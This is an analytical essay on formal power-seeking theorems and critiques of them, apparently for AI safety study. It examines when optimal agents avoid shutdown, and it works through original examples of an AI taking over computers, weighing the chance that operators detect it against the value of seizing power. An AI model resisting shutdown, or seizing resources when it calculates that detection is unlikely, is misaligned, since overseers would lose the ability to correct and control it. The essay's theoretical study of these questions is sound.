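# Costs and adversarial responses missing from formal power-seeking theorems

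## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised agents that always take the best available course of action for some goal. They give conditions under which a large share of all possible goals lead to the same intermediate behaviour of staying in operation and keeping options open. AI safety researchers are interested because a machine that avoided shutdown whatever its goal would be hard to control, even if its designers had given it a harmless goal.

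Informal arguments that AI systems would seek power came before the theorems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These included protecting themselves and acquiring resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive until then, even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to gather matter and energy, which are useful for almost any project.

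Later retellings tend to drop the conditions Bostrom attached to this claim. He imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It keeps acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, but only if this doesn't require giving up anything that matters to it. His boldest claims concern an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. He wrote that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the analysis "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

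These arguments were informal, and sceptics suspected that they attributed human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tried to settle the question for one precisely defined class of agents.

### The agent and its surroundings

Their setting is a Markov decision process (MDP): a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. In the video game Pac-Man a state is the whole screen at one moment, and the next screen depends only on the present one and the player's move. A reward function attaches a number to every state and stands in for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much the agent values reward one step later. With γ = 1/2, reward on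 the next step counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away a quarter as much. A policy that takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore earns

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and it is optimal if no other policy earns more.

The model represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so the agent receives that state's reward forever. Shutdown is not inherently bad, because its reward, like that of any other state, is high under some reward functions and low under others.

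Turner and colleagues explain their results with a small example. The agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, and the other two lead to what we can picture as a left room and a right room, each with an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay permanently in either the upper or the lower state of the right room, but only in the lower state of the left room. If it visits the upper state there, it must return to the lower one immediately. The agent can't get back to the junction from either room.

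The right room plainly offers more than the left, and the left more than shutdown. To put numbers on this, the paper defines a quantity that it writes in capitals, POWER. It follows a familiar philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. One draws many reward functions from some distribution, finds for each the best value V* that the agent can get from a state s, and averages:

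POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula leaves out the reward of s because the agent is already there and has no control over it. Without the factor in front, the discounted total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor turns that total into something like a reward per step.

Suppose now that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In shutdown the agent has nothing to choose, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. From the lower right state it can settle wherever the reward is higher, there or in the state above, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. The lower left state takes slightly more work. Write a for the reward of the upper left state and b for the reward of the lower one. Staying put earns b per step. Going back and forth earns (a + γb)/(1 + γ), since the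 agent enjoys a only every other step. The better of these two plans is worth (max(a, b) + γb)/(1 + γ), which averages to

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

That is about 0.61 for γ = 1/2, and it falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. As one would expect, shutdown ranks lowest, the left room's state ranks in the middle, and the right room's state ranks highest.

One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER as the states the other leads to. Power-seeking in this sense is always a comparison between two actions. For example, staying alive with few options seeks more POWER than shutting down, but less than staying alive with many options.

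### The swapping argument

The figures above depend on the uniform distribution, a choice that a sceptic could reject. A distribution that puts all the reward on the shutdown state, for example, gives shutdown the highest POWER, so a useful theorem has to hold without a hand-picked distribution.

Turner and colleagues prove their result by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its values among the states. The example has eight states, so a reward function with eight different values has an orbit of 40,320 members. A result holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if in every orbit it is true of at least as many members as its opposite is. The paper extends this definition to probability distributions over reward functions.

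The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right with one that favours going right. The partner is formed by swapping the two rooms' rewards, entrance for entrance, upper state for upper state, and lower state for lower state. Every route through the left room has a matching route through the right room, so the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could previously earn on the left. The left room now has the right room's old rewards but fewer routes, so the agent can earn no more there than it previously could on the right. The swapped function therefore favours going right. Each left-favouring function has a different partner, so within an orbit the functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

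The argument doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the upper right state has a reward of 1, the lower left state 0.7 and every other state 0. An agent that weighs the future heavily goes right and stays in the upper right state. After the swap, the 1 is in the upper left state, which the agent can occupy only every other step, for an average reward of about a half. The 0.7 is in the lower right state, where the agent can stay, so it goes right again. The agent goes right under both reward functions, and pairs like this one are why more reward functions favour the right room than the left.

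"Most" is still a weaker word here than in ordinary speech, because the definition accepts a tie. For example, the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others form one orbit. Three favour going left, three favour going right, and the two that reward the junction or shutdown favour neither. The proof excludes orbits in which more members favour left than right. The definition also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though Turner and colleagues point out that people may in practice be more likely to specify some than others.

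### Four results and their conditions

The paper's Proposition 6.6 gives a general rule for comparing two states. Suppose that, once the states are relabelled, every plan that could be uniquely best from the first state has a counterpart from the second. Then the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward functions, at every discount factor. Plans that can never be uniquely best, such as pacing forever between the two ends of the right room, are excluded from the comparison. If the second state also offers an extra plan that some reward function makes uniquely best, the reverse claim fails, so the two states are not tied for every reward function.

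Proposition 6.9 extends the rule from states to actions. If the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, the first action tends to seek more POWER, provided the agent cannot return to the point of choice after taking the second. The first action also tends to be optimal, provided the agent can reach the states beyond either action only by taking that action now. Both conclusions hold at every discount factor. The junction example meets all these conditions, but few environments do, and Turner and colleagues call the symmetries hard to satisfy.

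Theorem 6.13 reaches further by covering only agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case γ = 1. Temporary rewards don't affect this average, so only the agent's long-run pattern of behaviour matters. It may stay in one state for good, repeat a loop, or move randomly with stable long-run frequencies. If one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither set shares any state with the remaining patterns that could be best for some goal, then for most reward functions an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second. Such matching sets arise in structured environments. For example, if a robot can move freely between three similar rooms, anything it can do for ever in one room it can also do in the others.

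Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown because it applies to any state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent could also reach and stay in a second state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the first, and with a third such state the reverse claim fails. The agent may still pass through a state without ending up there, as a robot may cross the middle of a room many times without settling. But an agent that enters a shutdown state stays there, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. In the junction example, the agent has four states in which it could stay for ever. With independent, identically distributed random rewards, shutdown is the best of the four for at most a quarter of reward functions.

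Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so any assignment of rewards to screens counts as a possible goal. In the position they consider, if Pac-Man moves left, a ghost kills him and the game stays on a "game over" screen forever, while the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Not moving left is therefore optimal for an agent that maximises average reward under most reward functions, though few of these functions resemble the real score.

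The corollary covers only immediate death, so it doesn't prove that Pac-Man agents will try to stay alive indefinitely. The game-over screen in the paper shows the final position, so different deaths can leave different screens, and a goal may well favour some later death over dying now. Turner's companion blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, instead assumes that every death leads to the same generic screen. On that assumption, and with rewards drawn uniformly at random, most agents that care enough about the long run avoid the ghosts altogether. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether the modeller represents shutdown as one state or as many.

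The discount factor, γ, also matters. In another example from the post, an agent can take a piece of candy, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. If the agent cares only about the next step, taking the candy and waiting are equally likely to be optimal under a random reward function. If it cares almost entirely about the long run, waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because it leads to two of the three endings. For the general theorem, the link between these two cases is incomplete. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the same holds for the probability that an action is optimal.

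Optimal agents do not always move toward states with more POWER, so these results are not true by definition. An appendix to the paper describes a fork where one path leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, when rewards are uniformly distributed and γ = 1. The path to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3. The end states reachable from it can also be reached from the higher-POWER state, but for most goals that route is a detour, and an agent that already knows its goal gains nothing from extra options that delay it.

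### What Turner and colleagues proved and what they conjectured

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs with certain symmetries. In these environments, keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions. For agents that maximise average reward, avoiding shutdown is also optimal under most of them when other lasting outcomes are within reach. Turner and colleagues go beyond these proofs in their discussion, where they imagine designers trying to deactivate a misbehaving agent and conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent it, "if physically possible". They also conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

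Corollary 6.14 requires that the agent can reach a lasting state other than shutdown from its current state, so it does not apply if every available action leads to shutdown. Whether a given machine could stop its operators from switching it off depends on the machine and the operators, and whoever specifies the MDP has assumed an answer before the proof begins.

No theorem proves the conjecture about resources. The model contains only one agent and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet formalized when an agent that seeks POWER takes power from others. One of their examples shows that an agent can preserve its options without doing anything people would call a bid for power. In it, a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies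 tend not to break it immediately.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, grants that such theorems support option-keeping and shutdown avoidance as widely shared aims. But he argues that catastrophe requires a much stronger premise, that a wide range of agents would pursue some such aim so far as to permanently disempower humanity. This seems right on the mathematics, and nothing in the paper by Turner and colleagues contradicts it. They state outright that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Showing that one can rearrange a good reward function into many bad ones does not show that designers will pick a bad one. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but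 that finding one without bad incentives may be hard.

Optimality is also a strong assumption, since real learning systems are rarely optimal and seldom see the whole state of their environment. In a second appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that faces five possible endings, two of which each require finding a single action among an astronomical number of useless ones. The formal definition gives the agent the POWER of five endings, which is 5/6 for uniform rewards. If the agent does not know how to find the hidden pair, it can in practice choose among only three endings, and 3/4 is the better figure. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the argument to a broader class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which need not be optimal. Turner has since judged the earlier work more harshly. In a May 2023 note added to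 the blog post, he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", arguing that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

His complaint is about how machines come to have goals, but another difficulty would remain even for a perfectly optimal agent with a fixed reward function. In the junction example, an agent that turns away from shutdown simply arrives in the next room. If a real system tried to avoid shutdown, people might notice and cut the power another way, or make the attempt take more resources. This raises the question of how the theorems apply when people can respond.

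## Where costs and reactions disappear from the proofs

The power-seeking theorems allow for opponents who fight back. A Markov decision process specifies what happens after every action, and this can include what other people do. In the Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues treat the movements of the ghosts, who are opponents, as part of the rules that determine the next screen. Their result about avoiding immediate death would make no sense without the ghosts.

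### Reactions written into the environment

Suppose an AI system runs on a few computers its operators have assigned to it. If it keeps to these computers, it can settle into either of two lasting outcomes, say two jobs it could do forever. If it takes over other computers, it can settle into any of five others. Suppose also that it maximises average reward, so that only the lasting outcomes matter. When nobody reacts, Theorem 6.13 implies that takeover is optimal for most reward functions. If the rewards all differ, each of the seven outcomes is best in a seventh of any orbit, so takeover is optimal in five sevenths.

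If the operators notice every takeover and always switch the system off, a single shutdown state replaces the five takeover outcomes. Keeping to the assigned computers then leads to two lasting outcomes and takeover leads to one, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour restraint, by two to one. A milder response that removed three of the five takeover outcomes would leave two lasting outcomes for each choice. The same proof covers all these cases, which differ only in their transition probabilities and therefore in the outcomes the agent can reach.

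The theorems therefore do include one kind of cost, the loss of options. Confiscation, confinement and shutdown all reduce what an agent can do afterwards, and even a successful bid for power might do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

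The model can represent a triggered response (detection, shutdown or a penalty that happens because the agent sought power) if the response follows a fixed rule and works by removing options. The problem arises when someone takes a result proved for an environment in which seizing power leads to more outcomes and applies it to a world in which seizing power may lead to fewer. Turner and colleagues qualify their remark about deactivation with "if physically possible", which covers whether resistance can succeed but not what follows if it fails.

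Theorem 6.13 is harder to apply when responses occur only some of the time. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can prevent an environment from meeting the theorem's matching requirement. In the example, if one takeover in ten ends in shutdown, the agent can no longer be sure of reaching any of the five takeover outcomes, though it can still be sure of reaching the two restrained ones. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the theorem no longer supports a conclusion either way.

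### Overseers who learn

In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An operator who follows a checklist fits this description well enough. But operators also read logs, test a system and compare its behaviour across many occasions. They may then treat two systems that are in the same situation and have just done the same thing differently, because they expect them to act differently later. In that case, the operators are responding to the system's policy rather than its visible state.

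This is a problem for the swapping argument, which holds the environment fixed while the reward function varies. Suppose the operators can test what a system would do, and connect it to the network only if it would not take over other computers. The proof pairs a reward function under which the system keeps to its own computers with one under which it takes over others. But the operators would never connect a system with the second reward function, so it could not carry out the plan the proof relies on. The environment does not stay fixed here, because changing the reward function changes the system's policy, and the operators respond to that policy.

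A modeller can fix part of this by including more in the state. If operators grow more suspicious after each logged violation, the state can include the number of violations, which makes the operators' reaction a fixed rule again. However, the 2021 theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state, and operators seldom disclose how suspicious they are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalised these theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, but did not see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

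Describing states in more detail also changes the count. Suppose the operators' records distinguish ten histories of good conduct. Each of the two restrained jobs then becomes ten lasting states, one for each history, and the twenty restrained outcomes outnumber the five takeover outcomes by four to one. This happens even if nobody would react to a takeover and the system has gained no new abilities. Recording takeovers in the same detail would restore the original ratio.

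Some overseers also anticipate what the agent will do and choose their response accordingly. Such an overseer is a second player, but a Markov decision process models only one player.

### What happens to a penalty

Some costs leave the agent's options intact. A takeover might require a long struggle or bring a fine, yet leave the agent with as many possible outcomes as before. In the 2021 model, such costs can only appear in the reward function, which assigns reward to states, so an action has no separate penalty.

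To make a struggle count against the agent, the modeller has to add a state in which the struggle takes place and give it a low reward. If the agent maximises average reward, this makes no difference, because a temporary loss doesn't change the long-run average. A takeover after a year of struggle is then exactly as good as one without any. With a discount factor below 1, the struggle does lower the agent's total reward, but the count over an orbit also includes reward functions that assign the low reward to other states instead.

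Attaching rewards to actions instead of states can reverse the result. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer has five possible moves at the start. Suppose he will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If rewards belong to the states he can reach later, most reward functions favour the ladder because it keeps him alive. If rewards belong to the first move alone, and the agent picks the move with the highest reward, the reward functions that favour one of the other four moves outnumber those that favour the ladder by at least four to one, even though all four moves are fatal.

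A lasting penalty survives the averaging, but the count still reassigns it to different outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach four lasting outcomes, three by seizing power and one by staying within its limits. Their task values, which measure how well each outcome serves the agent's goal, are 5, 4 and 3 for the seized outcomes and 2 for staying. Subtracting a penalty of 10 from each seized outcome gives rewards of −5, −6 and −7, compared with 2 for staying, so the agent stays.

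To apply the theorem's idea of "most", we consider all 24 ways of assigning these four penalised rewards to the four outcomes. Staying gets the highest reward, 2, in 6 of the 24 cases. In the other 18, a seized outcome gets it and the agent seizes power. In one of those 18, staying gets −5 and the seized outcomes get 2, −6 and −7. The penalty has moved along with the task values, so staying now carries it and one of the seized outcomes does not.

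If we instead rearrange only the task values and then subtract 10 from the seized outcomes, the best seized outcome is worth at most 5 − 10 = −5. Staying is worth at least 2, so the agent seizes power in none of the 24 cases.

The second method treats the loss as a fixed penalty, one that stays the same whatever the agent's goal is. The size of the penalty then matters, as it should. With the first method it has no effect on the count at all:

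| Penalty on each seized outcome | Cases favouring seizure, penalty rearranged with the task values | Cases favouring seizure, penalty fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 1.5 | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| 2.5 | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| 10 | 18 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Any fixed penalty above 3 rules out seizure here, because 3 is the gap between the highest and lowest task values.

Neither method is always right. A punishment is an event in the world, and an agent with an arbitrary goal may not mind it. A fine deters an agent that wants money but not one that has no use for it, and the theorems cover goals so varied that for some of them being fined is the best possible outcome. Rearranging the penalty is the correct treatment for such a collection of goals.

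But some losses stay fixed when the goal changes. A designer might add the same penalty to every reward function the system could receive, or an agent might have values that apply whatever else it is trying to do. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. If he took up a more expensive hobby, he would have more use for the money but would still object to robbing the bank just as much. Anyone who relies on a fixed penalty needs to identify something like this that keeps it fixed, because using the theorem's count means assuming that no such thing exists.

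### Whether the rearranged goals are realistic

The count includes every rearrangement of a reward function, however odd. The set of possible goals is therefore closed under permutation, which means that swapping the rewards of any two states gives another possible goal.

Turner later called this unrealistic. People reward machines for observable features, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or touchdowns in a football game. They are unlikely to specify most rearrangements of such a reward, because these would give a high value to one screen and a low value to a nearly identical one, with no simple rule behind the difference.

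However, restricting the goals to simple features doesn't always weaken the case for power-seeking. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to two end states or right to three. At least half of all rearrangements of the rewards favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a state, and the left has only triangles while the right has a circle and a star, this minimum rises to two thirds.

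In another example, an agent plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, and rearranging the weights will not make it collect them. Turner still expected that people can specify a wide enough range of goals for the theorems to apply in the situations that matter.

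The 2022 theorem makes this assumption explicit. Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision-maker whose choices depend on some setting, such as its reward function. They call the decision-maker retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to prefer the first set, a rearrangement of that setting leads it to prefer the second. If there are n such rearrangements for each setting, and no two of the resulting settings are the same, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. In the penalty example, n = 3 when the penalty moves with the task values, which matches the count of 18 against 6.

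Their definition also requires the rearranged settings to be among the allowed ones, and a fixed penalty can prevent this. If the allowed settings are the 24 reward functions with the penalty of 10 in place, the agent stays under every one of them. No allowed rearrangement makes it seize power, so it is not retargetable towards seizure and the theorem does not apply. Turner and Tadepalli describe such a decision-maker, a Pac-Man player that runs into the ghost whatever its reward function.

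"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" suggests that better training methods will probably produce more retargetable agents, because a good method can teach many different tasks. DQN, an early algorithm for learning Atari games, never gets out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward cannot direct it to any other room. Go-Explore explores much better, and changing its reward probably can direct it to other rooms. The paper similarly argues that the agents of 2022 were harmless because they could not learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

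That is a reasonable account of agents that don't know how to resist, but it is less informative about capable agents that have something to lose by resisting. In the penalty example, the agent knows how to seize power but never does.

Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 theorem concerns trained agents that face a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad lists it among the results that support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not about pursuing power as such. For trained agents, whether penalties matter depends on training. If training has given an agent a lasting aversion to resisting shutdown, and this aversion carries over to the new situation, then goals without it should be excluded when counting the agent's possible goals.

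Thorstad's 2026 paper goes further and questions whether counting rearrangements is any guide to likelihood. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As before, one of the crimes comes out best in 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values. Adding more crimes would raise that proportion, but it would hardly make him more likely to have been a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn values did not produce his preferences at random.

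Thorstad argues that it would similarly be no great accident if a superintelligent system with decent, imperfect training preferred shutting down to harming people. This depends on how reliable the training is, and he acknowledges that the 2021 model doesn't represent training at all. The example of the old lady shows why the proportion 18 in 24 is not a probability, but it gives no reason to think that the true probability for a machine is low.

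### The Dreamland problem

Counting states also makes the result depend on how the modeller divides outcomes into states. In the example of the extra computers, when the operators responded to every takeover, a single shutdown state replaced five takeover outcomes. The modeller could instead have kept five shutdown states, one for each job the system was doing when the power went off. The count would then favour takeover by five to two again, even though every takeover still ended with the machine off.

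Thorstad uses the same feature to make shutdown attractive. He takes Turner and colleagues' example of a junction with two rooms and replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

A large enough network contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. A network of three states is enough to match the larger room if the agent can also stay in each state.

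With 100 such states and independent random rewards from the same continuous distribution, an agent that maximises average reward settles in Dreamland at least 100/104 of the time, or about 96%. The single shutdown state was the best choice at most a quarter of the time. Very little has changed for the operators, since the agent is out of action in both cases.

In one of two replies Thorstad considers, a defender of the theorem accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad answers that designers could then easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it, so the theorem would not have identified a lasting threat.

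Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly, so adding more of them would not make Dreamland more attractive. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but objects that it gives up the style of argument that produced the original result. If a hundred states can amount to a single option, then we can infer little about whether an agent would choose shutdown or survival from the fact that a model has one state for shutdown and many for survival.

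The second reply seems better, and Turner's idea of rewards that depend on features can make it precise. If an agent's reward depends only on which task it is performing, all the sheep-counting states have the same reward and count as one outcome. Shutdown is then a single option again, as in the original model. But the states that follow a takeover need the same treatment. An agent that wants to do one particular job gains nothing from having five ways to hold extra computers if the job is done equally well in all five. The number of options therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent's goal, and a theorem that allows every state its own reward assumes that any difference might matter.

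### A theorem with explicit costs

An older result avoids these problems because it doesn't rearrange rewards. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares aimed to formalize Omohundro's argument that AI systems would want resources. Both had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the work in November 2015 as a poster for a 2016 workshop (*New paper*, 2015), so citations give either year.

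Thorstad's 2024 paper describes the model, in which the universe consists of separate regions, each with its own states and available actions. Over a limited number of steps, an agent distributes resources among the regions to maximise the sum of the values it places on their states. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns at least the resources the agent puts in, and sometimes more.

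The theorems give conditions under which the agent will take a cheap lunch. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, taking a cheap lunch there does it no harm. If the extra resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere than it could by taking nothing from the region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same is true when the agent cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds a bound c, the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

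Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is unspent, spent or disordered. Burning an unspent bit makes it disordered and releases a unit of energy, and restoring a spent bit uses a unit of energy. The agent values unspent bits more in some regions than in others, so it burns bits in the regions it values less and uses the energy to restore bits in the regions it values more. If humans live in one of the less valued regions, they lose their resources even though the agent has nothing against them.

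In this model, the cost of taking resources is part of the theorem's conditions. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that to argue that a machine indifferent to humans would leave them alone, one has to show that the resources it could take are not worth the cost of acquiring them. According to MIRI's summary of the paper, agents in the model trade and cooperate, but only while this gains them more than taking the resources by force or other means.

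The model thus allows for peaceful behaviour when force takes a lot of resources, but it doesn't specify what would make force take that much, or how much it is likely to take. Suppose the inhabitants of a region guarded their bits so well that taking one used up two units of energy. The agent would then lose a unit on each bit it burned, so burning bits would no longer be a cheap lunch, and none of the three theorems would apply to it.

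The separation between regions also limits how people can respond. What happens in a region depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. The inhabitants can therefore resist an agent that comes to take their resources, but they cannot retaliate elsewhere. For example, operators who lost control of one data centre could not respond by cutting the power to another.

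## What a chance of being detected does to the results

The power-seeking theorems still give a result if operators catch every takeover or none. Real monitoring falls between these extremes, where Theorem 6.13 no longer applies, as the example of the extra computers showed.

### Why the matching fails

The theorem represents each outcome as a list of long-run frequencies, one for each state. A job that the agent does forever gives a list with a single 1. If the operators detect a takeover and switch the agent off with probability d, the list has 1 − d for the outcome the agent was aiming at and d for shutdown. Relabelling the states reorders these numbers without changing them, so the takeover options contain no copy of the restrained options, even if there are a thousand times as many takeover options.

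The matching fails only when the risk is a triggered response, which the agent can avoid by not seeking power. Suppose instead that the system faced a background shutdown risk, such as a 10% chance of being shut down whatever it did, perhaps because its owners might run out of money. Every list would then contain a 0.9 and a 0.1, relabelling would work as before, and reward functions would again favour takeover by five to two.

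With partial detection, it is false both that "most" reward functions favour takeover and that most favour restraint. A proof for sets of outcomes that are only "almost similar", which Turner and colleagues hoped later work would provide, therefore would not help here. The example has eight lasting states: five takeover outcomes, two restrained ones and shutdown. The first reward functions to consider give 1 to one of these states and 0 to the rest. Two of these functions favour restraint and six favour takeover, including the one that rewards shutdown, because the agent can reach shutdown only by getting caught.

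Fifty-six reward functions give 1 to five of the states and 0 to the other three. Restraint is better in 20 of them, because it guarantees a reward of 1 while takeover risks a shutdown worth 0. Takeover is better in the 6 that give 0 to both restrained outcomes, and the other 30 are ties. A result holds for "most" reward functions only if no orbit favors the opposite result, and these two orbits favor opposite choices for every value of d between 0 and 1.

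### A worked example

The answer depends on further assumptions about the agent's goals. The calculation below is a new illustration, not a published result. An agent that seizes power undetected can settle into the best of n outcomes. If it does not seize power, it can settle into the best of m others. Each of these outcomes has an independent reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and shutdown has a reward of 0. The agent knows its own rewards and maximises its expected reward.

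X is the reward of the best seized outcome, and Y is the reward of the best restrained one. The agent gets X if nobody detects it and nothing otherwise, so the expected reward of seizing power is (1 − d)X. The agent seizes power when (1 − d)X is greater than Y. For a given X, the chance that one restrained outcome's reward is below (1 − d)X is (1 − d)X, and the chance that all m rewards are below it is (1 − d)^m · X^m.

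It remains to average X^m over all the possible values of X. There is a short cut, because we already know the answer when d = 0. All n + m outcomes are then equally likely to be the best, so the share of reward functions that favour seizing is n/(n + m), and this must be the average of X^m. Hence

share favouring seizure = (1 − d)^m · n/(n + m).

| Chance of detection | 9 seized outcomes, 1 restrained | 99 seized outcomes, 9 restrained |
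|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 57.8% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 67.5% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 0.2% |

The two cases give almost the same result without detection, but they diverge quickly as d rises. A majority of agents favor seizing power until d reaches about 0.44 in the smaller case, but only until about 0.065 in the larger one. In the smaller case, the single restrained outcome has an average reward of 1/2 and the best of the nine seized outcomes averages 9/10, so an agent has a lot to gain from seizing power. In the larger case, the best of the nine restrained outcomes already averages 9/10 and the best of the 99 seized outcomes averages 99/100, so few agents would risk losing everything for such a small improvement.

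Adding more seized outcomes changes this only a little. As n grows without limit, the detection chance at which the majority disappears rises only to 1 − 2^(−1/m). That is 50% if there is one restrained outcome, 29% if there are two and about 7.4% if there are nine. The original theorem depended on the ratio of n to m, but here the number of restrained outcomes matters in its own right, because each one makes it more likely that the agent can get something nearly as good without the risk.

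In the larger case, seizing power still leads to more POWER on average as long as 0.99(1 − d) is greater than 0.9, which holds until d reaches about 0.091. When d is between 0.065 and 0.091, seizing therefore counts as the power-seeking action even though most reward functions favour restraint. Turner and colleagues explain this kind of gap by noting that POWER depends on the mean of the optimal values, whereas the chance that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

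These results depend a good deal on the assumption that shutdown has a reward of 0, the lowest possible, because monitoring deters an agent only if the agent prefers to avoid shutdown. In the theorems, shutdown can have any reward, like every other state. If we draw its reward in the same way as the rest, but still let the agent reach it only by getting caught, the share in the smaller case becomes 0.9 − 0.4d, which never falls below a half, however good the monitoring. In the larger case the majority still disappears, but at a detection chance of about 15% instead of 6.5%.

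### How much better the best outcome is

Instead of uniform rewards, each goal could give a reward of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to everything else, including shutdown. If the rewarded outcome is a restrained one, the agent does not attempt a takeover. If the outcome requires a takeover, the agent gains nothing from restraint, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. The share of goals that favour seizing power therefore stays at n/(n + m) for every d below 1. With nine seized outcomes and one restrained outcome, 90% of these goals favour an attempt even if operators catch 99 attempts in 100.

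The goals at the opposite extreme are those that every outcome but one satisfies completely. If there are at least two restrained outcomes, at least one of them satisfies the goal, and the agent can reach it without risk. None of these goals therefore favours seizing power when d is above 0.

Both extremes follow from the same rule. The agent seizes power when the chance of detection, d, is less than 1 − Y/X, the fraction of the best seized outcome's value that it would lose by showing restraint. A paperclip maker that values every clip equally, and could make a million times as many with the world's resources as with its own factory, would accept any chance of detection below 99.9999%. If its factory instead gave it 95% of the value it could get by seizing power, a 6% chance of detection would stop it.

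Theorem 6.13 doesn't depend on how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, because every outcome in its environment is certain and the agent picks its favourite. Once an attempt can fail, the strength of the preference matters too, so two agents that rank all the outcomes in the same order may act differently.

A fixed penalty works differently again. Take the smaller case with no detection, and subtract c from every seized outcome, where c is between 0 and 1. The agent now seizes power if X − c is greater than Y. Averaging over X gives

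share favouring seizure = 0.9 − c + 0.1c^10.

The last term is negligible until the penalty c is large, so each increase of 0.1 in c removes about ten percentage points, and the majority disappears at c = 0.4. This agrees with the threshold for detection, because a 44% chance of losing something worth 0.9 on average is an expected loss of about 0.4.

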